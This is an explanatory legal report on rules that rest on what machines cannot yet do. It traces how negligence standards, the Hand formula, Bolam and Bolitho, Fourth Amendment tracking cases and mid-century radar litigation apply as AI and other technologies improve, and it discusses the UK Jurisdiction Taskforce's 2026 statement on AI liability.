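# Legal rules built on AI's current limitations, and what happens when those limits disappear

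## What does it mean for a legal rule to rest on what machines cannot do?

Anyone writing a legal rule about machines has to assume something about what the machines can do. That assumption is often the reason for the rule. Lawmakers or judges require a precaution, or waive one, because machines cannot yet do something or cannot do it reliably. Lawyers have no settled name for such rules, so this report uses the term "limit-based rules". Their wording stays the same as the machines improve.

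Progress in artificial intelligence can make such rules too burdensome or too lax, even if legislators never change them. One rule might require a person to approve every decision a machine makes about a loan or a welfare claim, because the machine makes mistakes and a person will catch some of them. As the mistakes become rarer, the review catches fewer of them but requires the same wages and causes the same delay, and eventually the reviewer may add more errors than she removes. Another rule might leave an AI system almost unregulated because the system is too weak to do much harm. If later systems can do serious harm and still fit the description in the text, they will be exempt too.

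### Negligence and reasonable care

Where no special statute applies, a person hurt by someone else's carelessness usually sues for negligence. Justia's *Torts Cases Outline* lists four things the claimant must prove: duty, breach, causation and damages. A duty is an obligation to meet a certain standard of conduct to protect others, and a breach is a failure to meet it. This standard, called the standard of care, is normally the conduct expected of a reasonable person, or a reasonable member of a profession, in the same circumstances.

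Suppose a pharmacist hands over two medicines that are dangerous together and the customer falls ill. The pharmacy had not bought available software that flags such pairs. The pharmacist owes customers a duty, and the illness is a harm, so the parties will dispute breach and causation. On breach, the court asks what a reasonable pharmacy would have done. Few people would call a pharmacy careless for not using a program that misses half the dangerous pairs. On causation, the customer must normally show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the breach, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. If the program would have missed this pair too, the claim fails, however careless the pharmacy was. Better software therefore strengthens the customer's case on both issues, because going without it looks more careless and it is likelier that using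 it would have prevented the harm.

The pharmacy can reply that it followed custom, meaning what the trade usually does. Courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, and in some professions they come close to treating it as the definition of reasonable care. This partly protects old habits, since a whole trade can be slow to adopt a good tool.

### Precise rules and general standards

"Reasonable care" is a standard, a general instruction that someone must interpret afterwards in light of the facts. A cap of 10^25 operations on the computation used to train an AI model is a rule in the narrow sense, and an engineer can check it by counting.

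Rules and standards each have a drawback. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) uses the speed limit as an example of a rule. If the aim is safe driving, a limit of 65 miles per hour forbids some safe driving at 67 and permits some dangerous driving, such as 60 on an icy road. Lawmakers accept the poor fit because drivers know what is allowed and the police can enforce a number. A standard can fit its aim closely, but people may learn what it required of them only after a court has ruled.

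Machine progress affects the two forms differently. A number that fit tolerably at the start fits worse as machines improve, until someone amends the text. A court can apply "reasonable care" to a program that often fails and, ten years later, to one that hardly ever does, and reach different results without any amendment. English lawyers have already read the standard this way in a 2026 legal statement on harm from AI, published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the statement finds that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently and also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. The statement doesn't bind courts, but it shows how a duty to use a machine can grow out of a standard that doesn't mention machines.

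### Four kinds of dependence

In the plainest kind of limit-based rule, the rule's author gives the limit as the reason. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a "search" under the Constitution when they used a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a telephone. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court recalled that its reasoning had rested partly on the device's "limited capabilities". A later reader can find that reason in the *Smith* opinion and ask whether it still holds.

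Some rules use a number as a proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold reflects what a model trained with that much computation could probably do, and it becomes a less reliable proxy whenever developers learn to get the same ability from less computation.

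A legal rule can also use human performance as its benchmark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That target is demanding while machines drive worse than people, but once most machines drive better, the most dangerous automated model on sale could still meet it.

The remaining kind is the hardest to notice because it may not be written down. The protection exists only because some task is slow or expensive. Surden calls the cause a "latent structural constraint", an obstacle that comes from the state of technology and that nobody designed as a safeguard. In one of his examples, public records of lawsuits contained social security numbers and bank details, but finding them meant visiting an office, asking a clerk for the files and reading perhaps thousands of pages. No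 law had to forbid the search, since hardly anyone would bother. That protection disappeared when searchable court documents appeared on public websites.

Surden argues that when the cost of searching falls, the effect on the people exposed is equivalent to repealing a privacy statute, except that nobody decided on it. The absence of a law is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers meant to leave an interest unprotected, since they may never have needed a law. A new statute does not fully restore the protection people lost, because high costs stop almost everyone from searching in the first place, while a law can only threaten a penalty afterwards. But high costs also block harmless searches, and a carefully drafted law can target harmful ones more narrowly.

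### Location tracking

American judges have dealt with this kind of loss at length in cases about following suspects. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. If what the police do counts as a search, they generally need a warrant, which a magistrate issues if they show probable cause. The Amendment does not restrict police conduct that is neither a search nor a seizure.

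In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a container of chloroform and followed the car that carried it from Minneapolis to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court found no search, reasoning that officers following at a distance could have seen the same journey. It left open what rule would apply if round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen became possible.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones* (2012), federal agents had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search. Five relied on the physical act of attaching the device, while the other four, in an opinion by Justice Alito, relied on the length of the monitoring. Before computers, Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Four weeks of constant watching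 would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense.

Alito also pointed out that if manufacturers built a tracker into every car, the police would have nothing to attach, and the majority's rule about attachment would protect no one. That rule rested on a technical limit too, since it helped the suspect only because the agents still had to touch his car. The majority did not make trespass the only test, so later cases could apply others.

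In *Carpenter*, police investigating a series of shop robberies obtained a suspect's phone records from his wireless carriers without touching any of his property. The records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, and the court order for them required a weaker showing than probable cause. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search. Chief Justice Roberts repeated Alito's point that surveillance used to be costly and noted that police could now do it at "practically no expense". He added that carriers kept such records on everyone for up to five years, so the police could trace a person's past movements even if they had not suspected him at the time.

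The government responded that the records were imprecise because they placed the phone only within a sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The majority declined to base its rule on that limit because carriers could already locate a phone to within 50 meters, and the rule had to take account of systems "already in use or in development".

Shortly before *Jones*, Orin Kerr, an American scholar of criminal procedure, proposed a general account of such rulings in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011). He argues that judges try to keep a balance of power between the police and everyone else, measured from an imaginary "Year Zero" when neither side had any tools. They raise the level of protection when a new tool makes evidence much easier for the government to get, and lower it when a new tool helps criminals hide evidence. Kerr compares them to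 a driver holding a constant speed over hills. He uses the second kind of adjustment to explain why the police may search a car without the warrant they would need for a house.

That baseline is the theory's weak point. Slobogin (2012) objects that the theory is essentially originalism, the view that the Constitution's meaning was fixed when it was adopted, and has the same problems. He also finds that most of Kerr's examples do not make a strong case. Alito's opinion in *Jones* partly supports the objection. He accepts the aim of preserving the degree of privacy that existed when the Amendment was adopted, but finds it almost impossible to think of an eighteenth-century equivalent of GPS tracking, and asks whether one can imagine a constable hiding in a coach for weeks. Here the baseline need not go back so far. The cost of following a car in 1983 is easier to establish than people's expectations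 in 1791, and the argument in *Carpenter* depends on little more than that cost.

Kerr advises the U.S. Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because early rulings are likely to be wrong. His second choice is rules written to apply only for a time. *Chatrie v. United States* shows the drawback of waiting. The case concerned "geofence" warrants, with which the police ask a company whose phones were near a crime. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By the time the Court ruled in June 2026, Google had moved the data onto users' own devices and said it could no longer answer such requests. The delay did less damage than it might have, because the police had been using warrants.

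*Chatrie* also took the protection further than *Carpenter* had. The records in *Chatrie* covered at most two hours, but located a phone to within about 20 meters, roughly every two minutes. The U.S. Supreme Court held that even brief access of this kind is a search, and left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough. Alito dissented in both cases. He had agreed in *Jones* that technology had removed a practical protection, but argued that legislatures might be best placed to replace it. He also continued to hold that an order to hand over a company's documents is not a search.

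### The error-free machine

One way to identify rules based on machines' limits is to ask whether the reason for the rule would still apply to a machine that made no errors. If it would not, the case for the rule weakens as machines improve. Better machines are not a reason to repeal rules whose reasons would still apply.

A requirement that a person approve a machine's decisions is unnecessary if its only purpose is to catch mistakes and the machine makes none. But the legislature may also have wanted the claimant to have someone to argue with and someone to hold responsible, and perfect accuracy provides neither. Many rules have mixed reasons like this, so we have to ask separately whether each reason would still apply if the machine's limits disappeared. A reason that still applies may justify a different procedure. For example, an official can be held responsible for a thousand decisions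 without having read every file.

For the lightly regulated system, "no errors" must include no failures at harmful tasks. A machine that never failed at those would be dangerous, so an exemption based on weakness would lose its basis too. When a protection comes from cost, the imagined machine must be cheap as well as accurate, because a flawless tracker that cost as much as a team of agents would have left Jones about as private as before.

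The rule in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) almost passes the test of imagining an error-free machine. Agents in the street had pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. As Kerr recounts, the device was crude, but Justice Scalia wrote the ruling with better ones in mind. It held that police conduct a search when they use technology to learn what they could otherwise learn only by entering a home, and an imager that saw perfectly through walls would only strengthen the reason for that rule. But the ruling added a condition, that the rule holds "at least where" the technology is not in general public use. Imagining an error-free machine does not expose that weakness, because the condition depends on how many people own the device, not on how well it works.

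## When is it negligent not to use a better machine?

American lawyers usually begin with *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In that case, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held the owner of two tugboats liable for a loss at sea because the tugs had no working radio receivers and missed a weather forecast. Most of the industry did not supply receivers either.

### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next morning the wind rose to a gale, and off Atlantic City, sixty or seventy miles farther north, the last barge behind each tug began to leak. Both barges later sank, but their crews survived.

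The barges were in poor condition and their pumps failed, so the court held their owner liable too. The tugs' masters had handled the storm well enough once it broke, and the only issue in the case against the tugs was whether they should have stopped at the Breakwater.

A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten in the evening. The master of another northbound tow learned the substance of the morning forecast, saw his barometer falling and took shelter at the Breakwater. Three more tows followed him, and two of their masters testified that they had also received the forecast or its equivalent. The evening forecast was worse, with winds "becoming fresh to strong". The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* did not receive it. The radios on board belonged to the masters personally, were "partly a toy", and did not work. The master of the *Montrose* said he would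 certainly have taken shelter if he had received such a report.

The tug owner's best argument was custom, since only one line of coastal carriers supplied its tugs with receivers and the others left the matter to their crews. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, agreed that common practice is usually reasonable. But he said a trade cannot set its own standard, because all its members "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

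Hand did not need that famous remark to decide the case. Some tugs had receivers and some did not, so he found no custom and said only that the owners who thought receivers necessary were right. The case would have been harder if nobody in the trade had yet bought one. Hand cited older decisions for the view that even universal neglect is sometimes no excuse, but he did not have to apply them.

He also dealt with a federal statute that required radio transmitters. A shipowner might argue that Congress had thought about radio at sea and chosen not to require receivers. Hand answered that the statute had no bearing on the case, because a ship uses a transmitter to call for help and a receiver to get news. Likewise, a law that requires one use of AI does not show that people may safely neglect the others.

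### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later Hand put this kind of reasoning into algebra. *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) concerned the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour that broke loose in New York harbor in January 1944. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and the barge sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee who looked after it had left the evening before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

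Hand wrote that an owner's duty to guard against such accidents depends on three variables: the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand used the formula to explain why there could be no general rule about leaving a barge unattended. The risk is greater when a storm threatens or other boats are constantly moving about, and the burden includes the limit on the bargee's freedom, since "he must go ashore at times". Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, in a harbor busy with wartime traffic. He left open whether a bargee had to be there at night, and suggested that custom might settle that.

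Choosing between a person and a machine is slightly different, because some risk remains either way. The burden is then the extra cost of the machine, and the benefit is the fall in expected loss:

added cost < (expected loss with the person) − (expected loss with the machine).

Some invented figures show how the formula applies to the pharmacy that has not bought software to flag dangerous pairs of medicines. The pharmacy fills 100,000 orders a year, of which 50 contain a dangerous pair. The pharmacist, checking by eye, misses 10 of the 50, and the software would miss 2. Each missed pair causes an average loss of £5,000, so the software would prevent eight errors and £40,000 in losses a year. If it costs £15,000 a year more than the check it replaces, the pharmacy is negligent under the formula for not using it.

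Suppose that the program also gives 1,000 false alarms a year. Each one takes up staff time and delays a medicine that the customer needs, at a cost of £30. This adds £30,000 to the burden, raising it to £45,000, so the pharmacy is no longer negligent if it doesn't use the program. The break-even point is about 833 false alarms. If the developer cuts the number from 1,000 to 800, the pharmacy acquires a duty to use the program, even though the law has not changed.

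A machine can also make fewer errors overall while serving one group badly. Ignoring false alarms, suppose that 40 of the dangerous pairs each year are in orders for adults and 10 are in orders for children. The pharmacist misses 8 of the adults' pairs and 2 of the children's. A different program, which knows little about children's doses, misses 1 of the adults' and 4 of the children's. Its seller can truthfully advertise that it halves the number of errors, from 10 to 5. At £5,000 per error, it saves £25,000 a year for £15,000, so buying it is worthwhile under the formula, even though children are now twice as likely to be harmed. But if an error costs £20,000 when the patient is a child, the total expected loss rises from £80,000 to £85,000, and buying it is no longer worthwhile.

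The best choice here is to use the program for adults, where it saves £35,000, and keep the pharmacist's own check for children. So the formula has to be applied separately to each kind of case in which the machine performs differently. Even then, the formula lets a gain to one group offset a loss to another, which some lawyers reject.

Hand offered the algebra only to make an idea clearer, and the inputs are seldom known this precisely. The formula is not part of English law. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, says it makes explicit a balancing exercise that English judges already carry out without numbers. They consider how likely and serious the harm was, how burdensome the precaution would have been, and how useful the defendant's conduct was to society.

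### Bolam and Bolitho

When a professional is sued, English judges leave much of that balancing to the profession. The leading case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Mr Bolam suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital had given him without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, and the hospital won. The page *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* on isurv, an information service for surveyors, describes the test as widely accepted for professional negligence in all fields.

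Hand's argument against the tug owner, that the owners who bought receivers were right and the others too slack, would not be enough under Bolam. An English claimant who shows that many professionals use a device has not yet won, because those who don't use it may also be a responsible body of professionals.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limits that protection. In 1984 a two-year-old boy suffered catastrophic brain damage in hospital when his breathing failed and his heart stopped. A doctor had not come when a nurse called her. The hospital accepted that this was a breach of duty, but the doctor said she would not have put a breathing tube into the boy even if she had come, and expert witnesses disagreed about whether she should have. The House of Lords, then the highest English court, held that judges need not accept a professional opinion that has no logical basis,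 and that experts must have weighed the risks and benefits where the question involves them. The Lords thought judges would seldom reject the view of distinguished experts, and they did not reject the experts' view in this case.

A claimant can use the Bolitho qualification to challenge a profession that is slow to adopt available tools. Practitioners who have compared a program with their own methods and rejected it because of its false alarms have a logical basis for their opinion, but if they have never looked at it, a judge has little to defer to. Most of the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* would have been vulnerable to this challenge. Hand remarked that they relied on their crews for radio, "so far as they can be said to have relied at all".

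### The Legal Statement of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which applies these principles to AI. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and its chairman, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is the senior civil judge in England and Wales. Six barristers drafted the Statement after a public consultation. Judges are free to disagree with it, but they may well follow it. Fountain Court Chambers (2026) points out that English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency.

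It treats AI as a tool like any other. In a passage quoted by Legal Futures, it makes breach depend on whether a colleague of similar rank and specialism, acting reasonably, ought to have used AI in the circumstances. A court would decide this by looking at any rules or guidance from the professional body and at expert evidence.

Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the Statement's three examples. The first is a radiologist who does not use a system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours and could have been bought at a reasonable cost. Because the drafters assume a high benefit and a modest burden, the example settles little about ordinary products. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the radiologist is exposed to criticism especially if the decision not to use the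 system could not withstand logical analysis (the Bolitho qualification).

In the second example, an auditor fails to use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, more than any human team could read in practice. Hand made a similar point about the receivers, which gave tug masters warnings of danger that they could not have got any other way. In the third example, a solicitor is at fault for failing to tell a client that AI might help to review a large volume of documents. The solicitor's duty is to advise, and the client can decline the tool.

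The drafters also warn that someone who does not understand a tool, or does not oversee its output, may fall below the standard. So a firm cannot protect itself just by buying whatever is available. It has to choose a tool and train its staff, and both add to the burden side of the calculation.

4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* noted that few cases about AI harm had reached the courts when the Statement appeared. The drafters mostly reasoned by analogy from cases about other tools, and it is uncertain how far judges will extend the analogy.

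### What a claimant has to prove

A person who blames an injury on someone's failure to use a machine has to prove several things, and *The T.J. Hooper* illustrates each. First, the machine must have been available when the harm occurred. In that case, receivers were on sale, and the masters had some on board. Availability also decided a later American case about weather radar in airliners.

The machine must have been reliable, though not perfect. Hand described a suitable receiver as "reasonably reliable if kept up". For an AI system, the relevant evidence is how it performs in ordinary use with ordinary staff, which a good score in the developer's own tests may not show.

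The better machine must have been affordable. A radio receiver came at "small cost", but the licence can be a small part of what an AI system costs. Berz reports, for example, that Britain's National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for bringing AI into use, 20 of them required by law.

The machine must also have suited the case. Hand limited his ruling to tugs that tow heavy barges strung out over half a mile, because such tugs have little power to manoeuvre and do not go out in weather that sturdier ships can face. In the pharmacy example, an injured child could not complain that the pharmacist failed to use a program that is worse for children. Berz adds that the machine should be compared with the particular professional, since a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the one who treated the claimant.

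Finally, the claimant must prove that using the machine would probably have made a difference, meaning that this is more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities").

### Proving what the machine would have said

In *The T.J. Hooper* this last step was easy. The court had the text of the forecast, which was the same for every receiver within range. It could also rely on what other masters had done after a milder forecast, and on the *Montrose* master's testimony about what he would have done.

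A claimant who complains that someone did not use AI may have no equivalent of the Arlington forecast, because what a system would have produced can depend on its version, its settings and how the user phrased the question. Some systems also give different answers to the same input. Clyde & Co identify this as a difficulty for claimants, who must prove what would probably have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care.

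How hard it is to show what the program would have said depends on the task. If the input survives, as a prescription or a set of accounts usually does, an expert can run the program on it. If the answers vary, the expert can run it many times, and a system that gives the warning in 70 runs out of 100 would probably have given it on the day. The expert needs the version on sale at the time, which the developer may have replaced. If the user would have had to type a question, the expert also has to guess what she would have typed.

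General accuracy statistics are a poor substitute for rerunning the program. Suppose that a third pharmacy program, again with invented figures, misses 6 of the 50 dangerous pairs a year, and that the pharmacist misses those 6 and 4 others. The program would have prevented four errors and £20,000 of harm for an added cost of £15,000, so under the Hand formula the pharmacy should have bought it. But each of the ten injured customers can show only a 4 in 10 chance that the program would have caught the pair that hurt him. If nobody can rerun the program, all ten claims fail, even though the pharmacy was careless and the program would have protected four of the customers.

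This program catches 88 percent of dangerous pairs but only 40 percent of those the pharmacist misses. Only the second figure matters to her victims, so the first would have misled a court. English judges are in any case wary of deciding an individual claim from statistics about a population.

The claimant then has to show what the professional would have done with the warning. In *Bolitho*, the House of Lords faced the same kind of question about a doctor who never came. The family could succeed by proving that she would have put in a breathing tube if she had come, or that it would have been negligent not to. A customer of the pharmacy would likewise have to prove that the pharmacist would have acted on the alert, or that no competent pharmacist could have ignored it. The second is harder to prove if the program gives so many false alarms that ignoring one is understandable.

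Judges can sometimes ease a claimant's burden by drawing inferences against a party who should have kept evidence and did not, or by viewing the claimant's evidence more favourably. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), which Berz discusses, an employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), by contrast, the defendant had no duty to keep the missing call log, and the judge drew no inference from its absence. These doctrines help most when someone used an AI system and deleted the record. A professional who never used one has no output to preserve, so the claimant must ask instead whether the professional kept the inputs.

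The other doctrine is "material contribution to damage", under which a claimant may succeed by showing that the negligence contributed significantly to the harm, without proving that the harm would not have happened otherwise. According to the Statement, there is no reason in principle why it cannot apply to AI. But if a program would not have raised an alert, failing to use it contributed nothing to the harm, so it is still necessary to find out whether it would have raised one.

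### The objection from hindsight

These lawsuits begin after an accident, when it is clear which device would have prevented it. A court could easily conclude that a careful person would have bought that device, and buying each new device would then become a duty as soon as someone was hurt without it.

Judges have several defences against this, and one is to assess a decision by what people could have known when they made it. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. Nobody in ordinary practice then knew of that danger, and the claim failed. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The House of Lords took the same approach in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1985), where Lord Scarman said it is not enough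 to show that later events proved an operation unnecessary, if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the decision at the time.

Hand was also careful about this in *The T.J. Hooper*. He admitted that even the evening forecast "scarcely foretold" a gale of forty to fifty miles an hour, so he asked whether the forecast as broadcast would have sent a prudent master into shelter. The four tows at the Breakwater were strong evidence that it would, because their masters had chosen to shelter before anyone knew how bad the storm would be. A claimant in an AI case could look for the same kind of evidence, such as competitors who had adopted the tool for the same task before the harm occurred.

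Still, the objection has some force. Hand wrote in 1932 that a good receiver "can now be got at small cost", but the barges had sunk in 1928, so the relevant price was the one four years earlier. Both tugs had sets, which suggests that the slip made no difference to the result, but a similar slip could matter a great deal for a technology whose cost and accuracy change within months.

Courts also have no formula for deciding when a duty to use a machine begins. An organisation must find the tool, test it and train its staff, and by the time it has finished, a better version may be on sale. The Bolam test gives defendants more time, because they are not negligent as long as a responsible body of their colleagues still works without the machine for defensible reasons. People injured in the meantime bear the consequences of that delay. Hand's approach shortens the delay but risks blaming firms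 whose caution was reasonable.

Hindsight can affect the finding on causation even if the judge has kept it out of the question of breach. An expert who runs this year's version of a program on a three-year-old file credits the old version with abilities it may not have had. The court can avoid this by requiring the expert to use the version that was on sale at the time, if the developer kept a copy.

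## How did courts treat radar as it became reliable?

Radar went from a wartime novelty to compulsory equipment in about thirty years, and there were lawsuits over it for most of that time. It detects solid objects by sending out pulses of radio waves and showing the echoes on a screen. After the Second World War, airlines and shipowners had to decide whether to buy it, and when there was an accident, someone usually argued that a careful operator would already have done so.

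### A thunderstorm over Wisconsin

On 29 August 1948 a Northwest Airlines flight from Chicago to Minneapolis flew into a violent thunderstorm. The left wing tore off, and all 36 people on board died. The wing had broken at a joint weakened by metal fatigue, so Northwest sued the manufacturer, the Glenn L. Martin Company, for careless design. Martin argued that Northwest was partly to blame, among other things because it had not fitted the plane with radar that would have let the pilot steer around the storm.

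Northwest could show that early in 1948 it had spent several months studying whether radar would help its pilots avoid high ground, other aircraft and storms. Judge Stewart recounted in *Northwest Airlines, Inc. v. Glenn L. Martin Company* (1955) that the airline had concluded that the sets on sale were trustworthy in about 95 percent of cases and likely to be "dangerously misleading" in the other 5 percent. The screen was also too dim to use in daylight, and no one could make sense of the echoes without watching them continuously for at least five minutes.

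No American airline used radar in 1948, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not accept that as a complete defence. "Customary practice is not ordinary care; it is but evidence of ordinary care," Stewart wrote. Northwest won the point because the evidence did not show that an airline could buy a set that worked. Three experts, including one for Martin, had testified that the sets then on the market were unsatisfactory. Military planes and a government thunderstorm study in 1946 and 1947 had used radar successfully, but that did not prove that a working set was available to airlines. Stewart therefore held that the trial judge should not have put the radar question to the jury. He suspected that Martin had pressed the point because "the very word 'radar' is enough to capture the imagination". The trial judge's error was one of Stewart's reasons for ordering a new trial.

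Judge McAllister dissented on the same evidence. He thought that radar's ability to give an accurate picture 95 percent of the time was some reason to install it, and that a jury should have weighed that against the drawbacks.

The 95 percent figure proves little by itself, because neither judge had anything to compare it with. If pilots without radar misjudged one storm in five, a set that misled them one time in twenty would have prevented most of those mistakes. If they misjudged only one in fifty, relying on the set would have left them worse off. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't reflect the conditions of this flight. The plane broke up at about five o'clock on an August afternoon, when a pilot could hardly have read the screen, according to Northwest.

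American regulators later required weather radar in airliners, and by the end of 1967 they had extended the requirement to nearly all large cargo-only planes.

### Ships that had radar and collided anyway

Radar was useful earlier at sea, and many of the first lawsuits concerned ships that already carried it. Nicholas Healy, an American admiralty lawyer, reviewed about seventeen American, English and Canadian decisions in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1957). He was writing a few months after the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* had collided in the open sea though both had modern radar, and newspapers were asking how that could happen.

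Part of his answer was that the public imagined radar as a kind of television. A radar screen of the time showed another ship as a small dot of light. One look gave its distance and direction but not its course or speed. To find those, an officer had to take several readings, mark them on a sheet, draw a line through them and calculate the other ship's speed from the times. He had to do this before he could tell whether the two ships were going to meet.

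No statute or regulation required a merchant ship to carry radar in 1957. Healy thought that once radar became standard, courts might treat its absence as a fault even without a statute. In the *Chusan* case in 1955, an English judge had remarked that one could expect to find radar on a modern ship. But an American court had held in 1950 that a destroyer was not deficient for lacking navigational radar in 1942.

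The first American radar decision faulted a ship for not using its radar, at a time when most ships had none. On 21 October 1945 the *Thomas Barry*, an army transport, sighted a heavy fog bank in the Atlantic and kept going at 18 knots. It entered the fog about 22 minutes later and within a minute struck and sank the trawler *Medford*, killing seven men. The *Barry* had a radar set and two trained operators with no other duties, but nobody switched the radar on. The court called this the "most serious and sinister aspect" of the case, because the radar would have revealed the trawler in ample time.

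Later judges limited the duty to situations where a careful navigator would see the need. The officers of the *Haiti Victory* were not at fault for leaving their radar off in clear weather, because they had no reason to suspect that a fog patch hid another ship. The master of the *Isaac T. Mann* had turned his off in fog because interference was producing false targets. The court exonerated him and observed that it might be "foolhardy and hazardous" for a navigator who doubted what he saw to keep using radar. But courts in all three countries treated misreading a good radar picture as a fault.

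These rulings arguably punished owners for buying safety equipment. In the same fog, a ship with radar could be at fault for neglecting it, while a ship without radar could not. The judge in the *Australia Star* case, one of the earliest, replied that the law expects more of a person who can see than of a blind one, and that this ship "chose to remain blind when she had the means to see". Healy added that a steamship owner has to maintain engines that a sailing ship doesn't have. This answer is fair to collision victims, but an owner who doubted that his officers would use radar properly still had a legal reason not to install it.

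### The older duties stayed

Ships' masters might have hoped that radar would at least free them from the older rules for sailing in fog. Those rules required a ship to post a lookout and to go slowly enough to stop within half the distance its crew could see, so that two ships meeting head-on could both stop in time. A ship also had to stop its engines if it heard a fog signal ahead from a vessel whose position was not "ascertained".

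Courts kept all three duties. On the third, the House of Lords accepted that radar might in theory ascertain a position if one man watched the screen continuously and plotted what he saw. The officers in that case had not done so, and Healy doubted that anyone could satisfy a court in practice, since the signal might come from a boat that the radar had missed.

Courts had good evidence that officers trusted radar too much, a tendency now called automation bias. The *Wilson Victory* ran through thick fog at 15 knots and hit a fishing trawler, the *Bucentaur*, which never appeared on its radar. The captain had slowed down in similar fog four hours earlier, and the pilot admitted that they would have slowed again if the radar had not been working. An expert called by the ship's side conceded that this radar model could easily miss low-lying boats, and everyone on the bridge knew that there were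 such boats in the area. The court called radar "an aid, not a substitute, for prudent seamanship". In the *Anna Salem* case, both ships had radar, and the English judge concluded that they would probably not have collided without it.

Healy reported a marked fall in collisions overall, and lawsuits arose only from voyages that went wrong, so those cases do not show that radar made the sea more dangerous. They do show why a judge in the 1950s would not let a captain rely on radar instead of caution. Shipping companies did so anyway. Healy called it common knowledge that most ships with radar, especially liners with schedules to keep, were run with little regard for the speed rule.

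Healy thought that the speed rule would last until radar became foolproof and every vessel had to carry and use it. The first condition makes this a limit-based rule, because it ties the rule to radar's failure to detect some vessels in fog. The second condition would matter even with flawless radar, because the crew of a trawler without a set cannot see the liner coming. If the liner is slow, they have more time to hear its signal and move.

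### Ships without radar or loran

Courts continued to excuse ships for lacking radar for years after 1957. In a case about a scallop-fishing boat whose radar had a blind spot, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (1958) remarked that it would not have found the boat unseaworthy even if it had carried no radar. A ship is seaworthy if it is reasonably fit for its intended voyage, and an owner who sends out an unfit ship may have to pay for lost cargo.

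The fullest argument about missing equipment came in a lawsuit over a shipload of wheat. In December 1960 the freighter *Portland Trader* left Vancouver, Washington, for Calcutta. At two in the morning on 5 January 1961 it struck Tubbataha Reef, in the Sulu Sea in the Philippines, and it later went aground there. The ship had neither radar nor loran, a system that fixes a ship's position by comparing radio signals from stations on shore, although loran signals covered the whole Sulu Sea. The government of India, which had bought the wheat, sued in the name of its president and relied on *The T.J. Hooper*.

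In *President of India v. West Coast Steamship Company* (1962), Judge Kilkenny found for the shipowner. Some companies used radar or loran and others did not, and most tramp steamers, which carry cargo wherever it is offered, had neither. He found that the use of radar on such ships was "still in a period of transition", even though the law on sea cargo put the burden of proof on the owner and required the judge to resolve doubts in favor of the cargo. The Ninth Circuit adopted his opinion as its own in *The President of India v. West Coast Steamship Company* (1964), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that May.

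In that case the trade had been just as divided over radio receivers, yet the tug owner lost. What the crews knew helps explain the difference. The tug masters had no other warning of the gale, but the *Portland Trader*'s master knew that the reef was near and mostly under water, and he spent about four hours zigzagging in the dark to find it. Kilkenny thought that a prudent master would have waited a few hours for daylight, a minor delay on a voyage to India. He treated the master's conduct as the sole cause, and the statute excuses shipowners for their masters' navigational errors.

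Still, Kilkenny thought ships like this one might well be unseaworthy without radar or loran "in the not too distant future".

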